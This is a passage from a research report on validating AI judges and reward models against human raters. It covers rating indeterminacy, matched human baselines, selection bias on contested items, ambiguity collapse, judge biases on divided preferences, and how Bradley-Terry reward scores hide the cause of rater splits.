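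The lost information matters when an AI judge chooses differently from people in cases where both answers seem reasonable. Suppose we run two AI judges many times each on the comment. Judge A matches the human raters in how often it finds "toxic", "not toxic" or both reasonable, but it always chooses "not toxic" when it finds both reasonable. Judge B never finds both answers reasonable in the same run.

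| | Chooses "toxic" when forced | Accepts "toxic" as reasonable |
|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 35% | 50% |
| Judge A | 20% | 50% |
| Judge B | 35% | 35% |

On forced choices, Judge B matches people perfectly and Judge A is 15 points off. Suppose a website removes any comment that at least 40% of raters could reasonably call toxic. The website would remove this comment if it relied on the human raters or Judge A, but would leave it up if it relied on Judge B. A developer who picked the judge by forced-choice agreement would pick Judge B and get the wrong decision on this comment.

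Guerdan and colleagues found reversals of this kind with eight commercial models on 11 rating tasks. In a task on toxic online comments, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first under forced choice and Mistral Small ranked seventh. But Mistral Small most often matched people's decisions about whether to allow or suppress a comment, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% less consistent with those decisions than Mistral Small was. The final version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a largest shortfall of 31%.

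These "human decisions" are partly simulated. The existing datasets contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often a rater who chose the negative answer would also have accepted the positive one. In the example above, this probability is 15/65, or 23%. They varied it across the range they had measured in AI judges, which was 10% to 53% for one task, rating the fluency of summaries. The best forced-choice measure compares the whole spread of answers instead of just the most common one. At assumed values up to about 20% to 30%, judges picked with this measure were almost as good as those picked with response sets. The 30% figure is therefore evidence that forced choice can badly misrank judges under plausible assumptions, but how often it does so with real raters is unknown.

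When a task depends on perception, Elangovan and colleagues also recommend comparing the distribution of human labels with the distribution of AI labels. This avoids treating the majority label as correct, but Guerdan and colleagues object that the labels are still forced choices, in which raters must pick one option even if several seem reasonable.

A small number of response sets can be enough. Guerdan and colleagues chose judges nearly as well when they estimated the translation matrix from only 100 items with both kinds of rating as when they knew the full matrix. But response sets contain errors too. The crowd workers in the AmbiEnt experiment accepted almost half of the decoy readings, and a rater who accepts too many options makes an AI judge's mistakes look defensible. The method also requires a fixed list of options, so it doesn't cover a score from 1 to 100.

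With response sets, a developer can define failure on an ambiguous item as giving an answer that few competent raters would accept. This tests the allocation hypothesis more strictly than counting disagreements with the majority, because an AI judge is no longer penalized for picking the less popular of two good answers.

### Matched human baselines

Any grader, human or AI, tends to agree better with the average of several raters' scores than with one rater's, because averaging cancels some of the raters' independent errors.

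The size of this effect follows from a simple model. Suppose that the true quality of a set of outputs has a variance of 1, and that each rater's score is the true quality plus independent noise, also with a variance of 1. The scores of one rater then have a variance of 2. Two raters have only the true quality in common, so their covariance is 1 and their correlation is

1 / √(2 × 2) = 0.50.

Averaging three raters reduces the noise variance to 1/3, so their mean has a variance of 4/3. An AI judge exactly as good as a human, with the same amount of independent noise, correlates with this mean at

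1 / √(2 × 4/3) = 0.61.

A researcher who compared 0.61 with 0.50 would conclude that the AI judge outperforms people, even though it was constructed to be no better than any of them. The inflated score rises as the panel grows, to 0.65 with five raters and 0.69 with 16, and approaches 0.71.

The fair comparison for the AI judge is a fourth person scored against the same three-rater mean, who would also reach 0.61. That person's score is the matched human baseline. Researchers with only one panel can estimate it by holding out each rater in turn and comparing that rater's scores with the pooled ratings of the others.

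*Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (Ozturk Birim, Marozzo and Kazancoglu, 2026) makes an unmatched comparison between an AI judge's correlation with the raters' mean scores and the raters' correlations with each other. Sixteen practising managers rated AI-written decisions in ten business scenarios, scoring each decision from 1 to 5 on respect for constraints, quality of justification, practicality, and how far they agreed with it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, as the AI judge, had a rank correlation of 0.715 with the managers' mean scores, while the average correlation between two managers, across all 120 pairs, was 0.158. The researchers concluded that the AI judge was more consistent with the consensus than any single expert was with another, although at least one pair of managers had a correlation of 0.88.

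The study gives no figure for a held-out manager, but the model above can supply a rough one. If two raters correlate at r on average, and all raters are equally reliable with independent errors, one rater's correlation with the mean of k others is

r × √(k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)).

With r = 0.158 and k = 15, this is about 0.34. Comparing 0.715 with roughly 0.34 is therefore fairer, and it removes about a third of the apparent lead. A judge with no noise would reach about 0.87 against all 16 managers. On this estimate, the AI judge matched the managers' collective opinion better than a typical manager did, so the mismatch alone doesn't explain the result.

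The remaining lead rests on little data. The 40 scores come from only ten scenarios, so one or two weak decisions that everyone marked down could produce much of the correlation. The managers gave an average of 4.58 out of 5, which left little room to distinguish good decisions from adequate ones. The AI judge averaged 3.53 and came within one point of the managers' mean on only 57.5% of the scores. It might be useful for ranking these decisions, but it would greatly underestimate how many of them managers would find acceptable.

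Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turn the matched comparison into a procedure for deciding whether an AI judge can replace human raters. It needs at least three raters and 50 to 100 items. The researcher holds out one rater and checks, item by item, whether that rater or the AI judge comes closer to the remaining raters. A tie counts in favour of both. The AI judge wins against the held-out rater if its share of favourable items is significantly higher than the rater's share minus ε, an allowance for the extra cost of human work. The researcher repeats this for every rater, corrects for multiple tests, and accepts the AI judge if it wins against at least half of the raters.

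The allowance, ε, makes a large difference. Suppose that on 100 items the AI judge comes closer to the other raters on 15, the held-out rater comes closer on 20, and they tie on 65. The AI judge is then at least as close on 80% of the items, and the rater on 85%. If ε is 0.2, the AI judge only has to beat 65% (85% minus 20 points). It wins despite agreeing slightly less with the other raters, so passing the test means that it is good enough for its price.

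Commercial models such as GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 passed the test on eight of the ten datasets that Calderon and colleagues tried. But the test gives only one result per dataset. If most of the items are clear, an AI judge could pass because of those and still be a poor substitute for human raters on the ambiguous ones.

A matched baseline also depends on which people are in the panel. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, used one AI judge, the largest of six Qwen2.5 models, to score 1,600 news summaries that two panels had already rated. The judge's scores had an average correlation of 0.55 with the mean rating of three experts and 0.04 with the mean rating of five crowd workers. A single crowd worker's ratings correlated at 0.62 with those of the other four. By this matched baseline, the AI judge failed to reproduce the crowd's ratings, but the experts'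 ratings predicted the crowd's no better than the judge's scores did.

The crowd workers' scores varied consistently with the news article but showed no detectable relation to which of 16 systems had written the summary. The experts' scores did depend on the system, but in their second round of rating the experts could see one another's earlier scores, which may have raised their agreement. Narayanan doesn't claim that either panel is right. An AI judge's high correlation with a panel is useful only if the panel's ratings suit the purpose, and correcting for noise can't show whether they do.

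### Selecting items by disagreement

Even with a matched baseline, looking only at disputed items distorts the comparison. Elangovan and colleagues illustrate this with a judge that labels items at random. When two people disagree on a yes-or-no question, their agreement is zero, but the random label always matches one of them. On a set of such items, the random judge therefore appears to agree with people more than people agree with each other.

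The same happens with graded scores. Suppose three raters score summaries of middling quality, each giving a 2, 3 or 4 at random, and a researcher selects the summaries that received all three scores. The rater who gave the 2 is 1.5 points from the median of the other two scores, 3.5. The rater who gave the 4 is also 1.5 points from the median of the other two, 2.5, and the rater who gave the 3 is exactly on the median of the other two. On average, a held-out rater is 1 point from the median of the others.

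Now a fourth rater, who also scores at random, rates the same summaries. This rater is only about 0.78 points away from the same pairs of raters on average. The fourth rater is no more skilled than the others but looks better because the researcher chose summaries on which the first three happened to disagree. An AI judge has the same advantage because its scores play no part in choosing the summaries.

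He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, designed a procedure to separate this effect from real differences in skill, which they call Consensus-Sensitive Judge Evaluation. They applied it to existing ratings of three kinds of software text:

- 1,163 short summaries of code, each with three ratings for whether the content was adequate, concise and fluent
- 400 commit messages, in which programmers describe a change to their code, each rated by six people for how well it explained what had changed and why
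- 124 pieces of code, each rated for readability by nine students

A code summary was classed as contested if all three of its scores differed, which happened for 3% to 12% of summaries, depending on the criterion and the programming language. A commit message was classed as contested if its highest and lowest scores were at least two points apart, which happened for 45% of messages for "what" and 50% for "why". Because the items were sorted by rater disagreement, the contested group may include difficult items as well as ambiguous ones.

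Within each group, He and colleagues calculated two gaps, again using Krippendorff's alpha:

- Raw gap = agreement among human raters − the AI judge's agreement with the median human rating
- Matched gap = a held-out human's agreement with the median of the other raters − the AI judge's agreement with the median human rating

A negative gap favours the AI judge.

GPT-4 and human raters judged whether contested commit messages explained why the code had changed. GPT-4's agreement with the median human rating was 0.63, while the human raters' agreement with one another was 0.40, a gap of 0.24 before rounding. That gap overstates GPT-4's lead, because a held-out human scored 0.57 against the other raters. Compared with the held-out human, GPT-4 led by 0.06, which is too small to distinguish from chance.

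He and colleagues then removed the selection effect with a split-panel control. They divided the six raters into two groups of three, used one group to decide which messages were contested, and used the other to score GPT-4 and calculate the human baseline. GPT-4's lead averaged 0.03 across all 20 possible choices of the selecting group. In another check, five raters selected the messages and supplied the reference label, and the researchers scored both GPT-4 and the sixth rater against it. The human led by 0.04, and both this difference and the earlier 0.03 were within the range of chance. GPT-4 kept a small but significant lead of 0.07 when the researchers compared its agreement with individual raters to the raters' agreement with each other, but that comparison used the original selection of messages.

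The code summaries needed a different control because three raters are too few to split. On summaries whose adequacy was contested, GPT-4-turbo led by 0.43 for both Java and Python code, even on the matched comparison. He and colleagues then put a human in the AI judge's place by holding out one rater and comparing that rater with the other two. They called a summary contested if those two disagreed. The held-out rater also led, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python. GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 when scored on the same summaries against the same two raters.

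This control is the most persuasive part of the study. The method makes a human rater drawn from the panel look as superior as the AI judge, though no one would conclude that this rater has superhuman judgement. When the AI judge and the human are given the same test, the human does better. However, the original comparison includes only 23 contested summaries for Java and 68 for Python, so the exact size of the difference is uncertain.

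AI judges fell short of people on some contested items. GPT-4's agreement on contested commit messages was 0.15, against 0.34 for a held-out human, when rating how well the messages described what had changed. But its shortfall was larger, at 0.28, on messages with only slight disagreement, so the results don't show that AI judges do worse relative to people as disagreement increases. How well a message describes a change is also a more factual question than how well it explains the reason, since a rater can compare the description with the code, where the reason may not be visible at all.

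### Unanimous items and newer models

Keeping only the items that every rater scored the same also distorts the comparison, this time in favour of people. A held-out rater then always matches the others, so the human baseline is 1.00 by construction, even though some of that agreement is luck. An AI judge can equal this baseline only by matching the raters' score on every item.

On unanimous code summaries, GPT-4-turbo scored 0.63 for Java and 0.68 for Python on adequacy, seemingly more than 0.3 behind people. On unanimous commit messages, GPT-4 also trailed people, scoring 0.87 for "what" and 0.58 for "why". He et al. checked how much of the human lead on commit messages came from selecting messages on which the raters already agreed. They used five raters to identify the unanimous messages, then scored the sixth. Human agreement dropped to 0.93 for "what" and 0.76 for "why". GPT-4 was still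 significantly lower, so people did have an advantage on clear messages, but a smaller one than in the original figures. For code readability, the same check cut the human lead over Mistral Large on high-agreement items from 0.27 to 0.13, which was no longer significant.

Alpha's weakness when one label dominates also affects the scores on unanimous items. He et al. attribute Claude Opus 4.8's score of −0.03 on the 85 commit messages with unanimous "why" ratings to this weakness. The negative score does not mean the model did worse than guessing in practice.

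Newer models have not closed the gap with people on these tasks. He and colleagues compared three of them with the best judge from each of the original studies, which was GPT-4-turbo for code summaries, GPT-4 for commit messages and Mistral Large for readability. Each figure is agreement with the pooled human ratings across all items:

| Task | Held-out human | Best original judge | Claude Opus 4.8 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.5 |
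|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary adequacy, Java | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.52 |
| Summary adequacy, Python | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| Commit message, what | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Commit message, why | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.17 |

The newer models did better than GPT-4 at judging what a commit message described, but elsewhere they mostly matched it or did worse. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the newer models because the original researchers picked their best judge for its agreement with these same ratings, and He and colleagues reused the original prompts unchanged. A developer who rewrote the prompts for a newer model might get better results. Still, the models' progress at writing code hasn't automatically carried over to rating code as these people did.

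On contested "why" ratings, the newer models showed the same pattern as GPT-4. They scored 0.50 to 0.56, above the 0.40 among human raters but below the matched baseline of 0.57.

He and colleagues also tested CodeVisionary and SE-Jury, two systems that combine several AI verdicts into one, both running on the smaller GPT-5.4-mini. On readability, they matched or exceeded the held-out human, scoring 0.52 and 0.46 against the human's 0.40. But SE-Jury scored −0.04 on "why", so adding more AI verdicts did not work for every criterion.

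For developers who want a single number, He and colleagues propose Human-Ceiling Agreement. It measures the average distance between the AI judge's score and the individual human ratings, on a scale where 0 is as far away as a random scorer and 1 is as close as people are to each other:

HCA = Σ w × (D_random − D_judge) / Σ w × (D_random − D_human)

Here D is the average distance from the human ratings of an item, and the weight w is D_random − D_human, or zero if that is negative. Suppose three people all give an item 5 out of 5. Their ratings are 0 points apart, and a scorer picking whole numbers from 1 to 5 at random would be 2 points away on average, so the item's weight is 2. If they give another item 1, 3 and 5, their ratings are 2.67 points apart on average and the random scorer is only 1.73 points away, so its weight is zero. An AI judge that gives the first item a 4 is 1 point away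 from the human ratings and scores 2 × (2 − 1) / (2 × 2), or 0.5. Its rating of the second item doesn't affect this score because that item's weight is zero.

This weighting keeps noisy items from distorting a ranking of AI judges, but it also makes the measure nearly useless for testing the allocation hypothesis. Contested messages make up half of the "why" ratings but receive only 17% of the weight. Contested code summaries receive 1% or less. An AI judge could score close to 1 while giving indefensible answers to almost every ambiguous item.

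He and colleagues recommend keeping human review for contested items. This is a reasonable precaution, since no one has shown that an AI judge is reliable on those items. But their data do not show that one more human rating would make the grade more accurate. On the contested code summaries, a held-out rater's agreement with the rest of the panel was close to zero, so a single reviewer's rating would be a poor predictor even of the other reviewers' ratings.

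## How AI judges and reward models handle ambiguous items

To test the first claim of the allocation hypothesis directly, researchers would give AI judges a set of ambiguous items and a set of complex items, then count the failures on each. The closest studies compare criteria that depend on taste or opinion with criteria that a rater can check.

### Subjective and checkable criteria

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) compares how AI judges and people rate chatbot answers in Indian languages. Its main dataset has 1,182 answers, in eight languages, to questions about health, finance and everyday life. Three people rated every answer on three rubrics. The researchers class one as objective: task quality, which covers constraints that a rater can verify. They class the other two as subjective: linguistic acceptability, which covers the language of the answer,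 and hallucinations, which covers invented content. Five AI judges, including GPT-4, Grok 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the same answers.

| Rubric | Two people | Two AI judges | A person and an AI judge | AI judge's share of the human level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 | 88% |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 | 66% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 | 58% |

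The first three columns give the average correlation between two single graders, so none of the figures is raised by comparing a grader with an average of several others. On linguistic acceptability, the AI judges agreed with one another as much as people agreed with one another, but the AI judges agreed with people much less.

Careless human ratings cannot explain this shortfall by themselves. Carelessness affects both sides of a comparison between two people but only one side of a comparison between a person and an AI judge. Noisier human ratings would therefore raise the percentages in the last column.

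Mukherjee and colleagues also express agreement as an angle. They subtract each grader's average from that grader's scores and treat the results as an arrow in a space with one dimension per answer. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is the correlation between the two graders' scores. The angle is 0° when the scores rise and fall in perfect proportion and 90° when they are uncorrelated.

To calculate the angles, the researchers held out one rater and compared both that person and the AI judges with the mean of the other two raters, so people and AI were measured against the same ratings. On task quality, the angle was 56.4° for the held-out person and 60.7° for the average AI judge. The gap was wider on hallucinations (63.8° and 73.1°) and linguistic acceptability (64.4° and 75.4°). Converting these angles back into correlations gives almost the same percentages as the table. Without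 this matching, AI judges would have appeared to do better than people on task quality, because their correlation with the mean of all three raters was 0.519, while the correlation between two people was 0.474.

These results fit the first claim, but they rest on a single objective rubric. Mukherjee and colleagues acknowledge that noisy labels, ambiguous items or the models' familiarity with the material could each explain the difference between rubrics. Still, the pattern appeared in all three subject areas, with AI judges reaching 85% to 92% of the human level on task quality and 49% to 66% on the other two rubrics. It varied much more by language. AI judges agreed with one another more than with people by 0.227 in Bengali but by only 0.005 in Telugu.

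A more serious problem is the decision to call hallucinations subjective. If a chatbot says that a savings scheme pays 9% interest, the claim is true or false, and a rater who has the scheme's rules can check it. By this report's definitions, such an item is settled, and it is complex if checking it takes expertise or a long search. The raters' low agreement may mean that some of them did not know the facts and did not look them up. If so, the AI judges' shortfall on hallucinations is partly due to failures on complex items, or even to correct verdicts that were marked wrong because they differed from the human ratings.

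The same question arises in the study's second dataset, which contains answers to health questions in Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam. The researchers classify the accuracy of medical advice as subjective, along with clarity, helpfulness and completeness. The AI judges' scores had an average correlation of only 0.09 with the human ratings and 0.18 with one another. There is no human baseline for these answers because the dataset pools its 15 raters.

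That leaves linguistic acceptability as the clearest example of a criterion on which competent people might differ. Its counterpart, task quality, can be checked but may often be easy to judge. The study is therefore good evidence that AI judges do worse on some matters of opinion than on settled questions. It does not compare the effect of ambiguity with that of a long document or a difficult proof.

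### Averaging several AI judges

If AI judges made independent errors on subjective rubrics, averaging their scores would cancel many of the errors. Mukherjee and colleagues tried every combination of their five judges and extrapolated to an unlimited number of judges. The table gives angles from the same human reference as before, so smaller is better.

| Rubric | One AI judge | Two | Five | Unlimited (extrapolated) | One held-out person |
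|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 60.7° | 55.5° | 51.2° | 50.0° | 56.4° |
| Hallucinations | 73.1° | 69.1° | 65.5° | 64.6° | 63.8° |
| Linguistic acceptability | 75.4° | 71.2° | 67.6° | 66.5° | 64.4° |

Averaging the scores of two AI judges was enough to beat one person on task quality. On the other rubrics, the average moved towards an assessment that the AI judges shared, which only partly matched the human one. For example, if every judge marks down colloquial Tamil, averaging their scores preserves the bias.

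However, the remaining gap is small. The extrapolated group of AI judges would reach a correlation of 0.40 on linguistic acceptability, compared with 0.43 for the held-out person, and 0.43 on hallucinations, compared with 0.44. A developer who can afford only one human rating might reasonably consider that close enough. A panel of five people would be a fairer comparison for five AI judges and would probably do much better than one person. The extrapolation also assumes that each new judge adds about 60% of the improvement that the previous one added, and five judges are hardly enough to establish that.

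Training on human ratings did not remove the shared view either. In an experiment with three smaller models on the health answers, training raised the spread of the judges' scores from about a third of the human spread to slightly above it. The angle between their scores and the human ratings barely changed. The trained judges used more of the scale but still preferred largely the same answers.

AI judges can agree more with one another than with people and still do no worse than a person. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested newer judges, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash, on seven datasets with graded ratings. On all seven, the judges agreed more with one another than with the human labels. Six of the datasets had several raters per item, so the researchers could compare the judges with a held-out person. They measured agreement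 with a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones.

The AI judges scored higher than the held-out person on four of the six datasets, by 0.03 to 0.07. They scored slightly lower on a set of dialogue replies (0.50 against 0.52) and much lower on essays by learners of English (0.18 against 0.50). The comparison slightly favours the AI judges, because their reference label averages one more rating than the held-out person's. Still, the AI judges were about as close to the consensus as a typical rater, even though much of this material was dialogue, where ratings depend heavily on opinion.

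Ambiguity in the essay task may have a different source. Human raters put 36% of their scores in the top two levels, while none of the judges in this comparison put more than about 4% there. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters followed conventions that the written rubric did not mention. A standard can therefore be clear to trained raters but ambiguous to a judge that has only the text. Adding a sample essay for each level to the judges' instructions would test this explanation. The explanation cannot be complete, however, because a different AI judge, Perplexity's Decider, had no sample essays in its instructions and still matched the reference score exactly on 51.0% of essay ratings, almost equal to the held-out raters' 51.4%.

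### Results sorted by consensus

Some studies look for the same effect by sorting items according to how much people agreed. *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen, 2026) introduced UPHELD, a collection of dialogues by professional script writers, such as one in which a chef guides a beginner through a recipe. Language models wrote alternative versions of individual turns, and five people compared each version with the script writer's original for content, style and reasonableness.

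| Human consensus | AI judge answering yes or no | AI judge scoring from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Two of five raters chose the most common score | 0.755 | 0.34 |
| Three or four of five | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| All five | 0.93 | 0.63 |

Each figure is the judge's agreement with the winning human score. The yes-or-no judge is not necessarily better than the five-option judge, since having fewer options makes chance matches more likely.

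Both columns rise with human consensus, as the first claim predicts. But they might also rise if the AI judge were equally competent on every item, because a reference label chosen by two people out of five could easily have been different with another five. The study reports no held-out human baseline that could separate this effect from a real decline in the judge's performance. Subasic and colleagues conclude that disagreement between people is a valid measure of the data's difficulty, but a split vote can equally come from ambiguity.

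The dialogues cover everyday tasks, chosen to limit the number of good replies. As a check, GPT-4o wrote two replies to each of 100 open-ended questions and 100 dialogue turns, then judged whether the two replies had similar content. They did for 74% of the questions and 93% of the turns. This suggests that the content of most turns is not very ambiguous, but it is weak evidence, because a model may give similar replies by choosing the same reading of an ambiguous question both times.

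*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* allows a comparison across three tasks: the images, the acronyms, and a job application message that people also wrote with a chatbot. GPT-5 and three human raters scored 54 results from each task. The study compares GPT-5 with the mean of the three raters but compares the raters with each other in pairs, so the human figures are not directly comparable with GPT-5's. The formula for a held-out rater can be used to estimate how closely a fourth person would have agreed with that mean.

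| Task | Two people | GPT-5 and the mean of three people | A fourth person and the mean of three (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target image | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Application message | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| Funny acronyms | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.32 |

GPT-5's correlation with the raters averaged 0.301 over the three tasks, and the raters' correlation with one another averaged 0.298. The study concludes that GPT-5 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with one another, and attributes the low correlations to the subjectivity of the tasks. Compared with the estimated baseline, however, GPT-5 probably matched or beat a typical person on the image task, which had a visible target, but reached a little under half the human level on the other two tasks.

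The difference is large and in the direction the hypothesis predicts. But with only 54 results per task, each correlation has a standard error of roughly 0.14, so some of the difference may be due to chance. The tasks also differ in more than subjectivity, since one produced pictures and the others produced text.

### A vague standard for brevity

Judging the same text on several criteria removes some of these differences between tasks. In *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (Porbeck, Adriano and Giese, 2026), 12 people with a software background each passed or failed the same 24 AI-written explanations of software failures on four criteria. Three AI judges marked the same explanations 12 times each.

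| Criterion | Human pass rate | AI pass rate | AI verdicts that matched a person's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifies the problem | 91% | 92% | 86% |
| Explains the causes clearly | 78% | 93% | 74% |
| Suggests useful next steps | 90% | 96% | 88% |
| Is brief enough | 58% | 90% | 58% |

Porbeck and colleagues conclude that AI judges need calibration on brevity but are reliable on the first three criteria, which seems too generous. A judge that passed every explanation without reading it would have matched people 91%, 78%, 90% and 58% of the time on the four criteria. The average AI judge did slightly worse on all four. It agreed with people on problem identification mostly because nearly all the explanations were good.

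On brevity, the AI judges agreed with individual participants about as often as another participant would have. The judges matched 58% of the human marks, and the reported spread of those marks implies that two randomly chosen participants would have agreed between 52% and 61% of the time. Because people disagreed about every explanation, no judge that gave each explanation a fixed verdict could have matched more than 67% of the marks.

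The AI judges were much more lenient than people about length, failing only 10% of the explanations for it while people failed 42%. A developer who relied on the judges to enforce brevity would therefore get many explanations that users found too long. The instructions are probably at fault, since they don't say how short an explanation should be. A word limit would make the criterion checkable, although people might still disagree about what the limit should be.

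### Ambiguity collapse

The 12 people never all agreed on the brevity of an explanation, but two of the AI judges, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast, gave the same verdict in all 12 runs on 83% and 92% of the explanations, respectively. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) uses the term "ambiguity collapse" for returning a single answer to a question with several defensible answers. In the paper's account, a model settles on one meaning of a term that people legitimately interpret in different ways, bypassing the discussion through which they would normally work out or contest the meaning.

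One of their examples is OpenAI's rubric for detecting political bias in ChatGPT's answers. The AI judge has to decide what counts as a legitimate viewpoint and as appropriate coverage. Suppose an answer about immigration has three paragraphs on economists' findings and one on the worries of people in a border town. Some readers would find this balance proportionate to the evidence, and others dismissive. The judge has to adopt one of these standards to score the answer, and a developer who sees only the score cannot tell which one.

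Defining the terms more carefully only partly resolves the ambiguity. A policy can define harmful content in detail and still leave a judge to decide whether a borderline post is harmful enough to remove.

Making AI judges agree on an ambiguous item does not resolve the ambiguity. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss an experiment in which a panel of models applied rules that Anthropic had written to guide its AI's behaviour. The models disagreed about what benefits humanity in 85% of the scenarios. Gur-Arieh and colleagues object to tightening such rules until the models agree. Reasonable people also disagree about what benefits humanity, they argue, so agreement among the models would only hide the fact that someone had chosen an answer.

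People also settle on one interpretation of ambiguous cases all the time, and any grader who has to choose between pass and fail must do so. Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that a model often has to pick one interpretation to be useful. They think AI is different because one system can apply the same interpretation to huge numbers of cases, users tend to treat its answer as final, and it lacks the procedures people use to challenge a court or a medical guideline. The point about scale is convincing. The other two depend more on how an organisation uses its graders, since a crowd worker who clicks "toxic" usually gives no reasons and hears no appeals.

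Their argument is conceptual, and the repeated brevity verdicts support it only weakly, because 12 runs of one model are more like one person answering 12 times than like 12 people. A better test would give the judge a way to express ambiguity and check whether the judge used it.

### Verdicts on divided preferences

In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a test of this kind with a judge that could declare a tie. They used two datasets in which people had compared pairs of chatbot replies. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs with four raters each, and HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 with three to five. The researchers called a pair diverging if raters preferred different replies and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. This was true of 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2.

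To find out why, they read samples of the diverging pairs and sorted the causes into ten categories, of which these were among the most common:

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting, such as lists and headings | 20% | 32% |
| An unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| A choice between two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
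| Errors in a reply | 14% | 24% |

The percentages in each column can add up to more than 100 because a pair can have several causes. Most of the causes are matters of preference or unclear instructions, so most of the pairs count as ambiguous. Errors are the main exception, because a rater who misses a mistake in code may prefer the wrong reply, which makes the pair difficult but not ambiguous.

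The researchers inferred the causes without asking the raters, as Sandri and colleagues did in their earlier work on tweets. The researchers' agreement about the causes was similarly modest, with a kappa of 0.59 for MultiPref and 0.58 for HelpSteer2.

The AI judge used a standard prompt from the makers of Chatbot Arena. In MultiPref, it named a winner for 73.1% of the pairs on which people agreed about the better reply and 42.6% of the pairs that most people called a tie. It named a winner about as often on diverging pairs (73.8%) as on agreed ones, so you could not tell from its verdicts that people were divided. The result was less clear for HelpSteer2, where the judge named a winner for 64.6% of agreed preferences, 51.9% of ties and 57.3% of diverging pairs, rising to 65.0% when the disagreement was strong.

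Zhang and colleagues argue that an ideal judge would call diverging pairs ties. That is debatable, since a judge that picks the more popular of two defensible replies has not said anything false. The larger problem is that its choices leaned consistently in one direction:

- When one reply complied with a sensitive request and the other refused, the judge preferred the one that complied in 68% of cases and the refusal in 18%.
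- When both replies refused, the judge favoured refusals that suggested professional help, which won 77% of their comparisons. Refusals that plainly stated an inability to help lost 71% of theirs.
- When a request was unclear, replies that answered several interpretations scored an average of 8.48 out of 10, and replies that asked what the user meant scored 6.94.

A company may have good reasons to make its chatbot ask for clarification or refuse certain requests. If an AI judge systematically scores another approach higher, the company's model will lose points for following a policy that many people would defend. The finding is therefore stronger evidence of a failure on ambiguous items than a low correlation with the majority would be.

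The researchers found the same problem in WildBench, a benchmark that uses AI judges to compare chatbots. They trained a model to predict disagreement and used it to pick the 50 most divisive prompts. Of these, 21 produced a mixture of compliance and refusal, and WildBench's judge preferred compliance every time. In six cases, one chatbot asked the user to clarify an unclear request, and it lost five of those comparisons. These numbers are small and come from judges that are now old, so the size of the bias may have changed. The source of the problem remains wherever a benchmark forces a choice between two policies without specifying which one the developer wants.

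### Conflicting and missing evidence

The ambiguous items in these experiments mostly involved style, taste, values or vague instructions. None required an AI judge to decide between contradictory sources, so the experiments provide little evidence about how a judge would grade the flood report with two conflicting death tolls. That report is closer to Ellsberg's original idea of ambiguity.

A judge could fail on such an item in a way that the rubric studies would not detect. It might rely on the first source it reads, or the one that appears more official, and confidently mark a summary as accurate. To test this, a researcher could give the judge each source alone and then both together, in either order, and have it label the summary as supported, contradicted or impossible to settle from the evidence. If the judge still marked the summary as supported when it had both sources, that would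 be a clear case of ambiguity collapse, and the researcher would not need to know the real death toll to identify it.

The closest evidence in these studies is about missing information. In one of the dialogue datasets used by Rao and Callison-Burch, some replies were supposed to draw on a fact, but three of the conversations didn't include one. On at least one of these items, the human raters all agreed, but the AI judges repeatedly gave the same wrong verdict. This suggests that models can mishandle missing evidence even when people find the answer obvious, but three conversations are too few to estimate how often this happens.

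### Why a reward score hides the cause of a split

A reward model has less room than an AI judge to express ambiguity because it gives each reply a single number. Many developers train these models with the Bradley-Terry formula, which turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the two scores. Solving for the difference gives

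r_A − r_B = ln(P / (1 − P)).

Training chooses the scores that make the recorded human choices most likely. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters prefer A. The logarithm of the likelihood is 60 ln P + 40 ln(1 − P), which is highest when P is 0.6. The best-fitting difference in scores is therefore

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405.

Raters split 60/40 on both the contract and the joke, so both get a score difference of 0.405, although the minority was wrong about the contract and only had a different opinion about the joke. Raters might also split 60/40 because they all find A very slightly better and choose almost at random. That gives the same difference, so nobody can recover the cause of a split from the scores.

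Developers often lose even the 60/40 figure by taking a majority vote before training. The data then show only that A won. For that pair alone, a larger score difference always increases the likelihood, so no finite difference maximizes it. In practice, other pairs and the limits of training keep the difference finite, but the label doesn't show that 40 people preferred B.

Later training can turn a small difference in reward into a near-certain choice. With the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model, ideal training multiplies the odds of writing A instead of B by e^((r_A − r_B)/β), where β is the penalty's strength. If β is 0.1, a reward difference of 0.405 multiplies the odds by about 58. A chatbot that started out writing A and B equally often would then write A about 98% of the time, although 40% of people prefer B.

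### Hidden context

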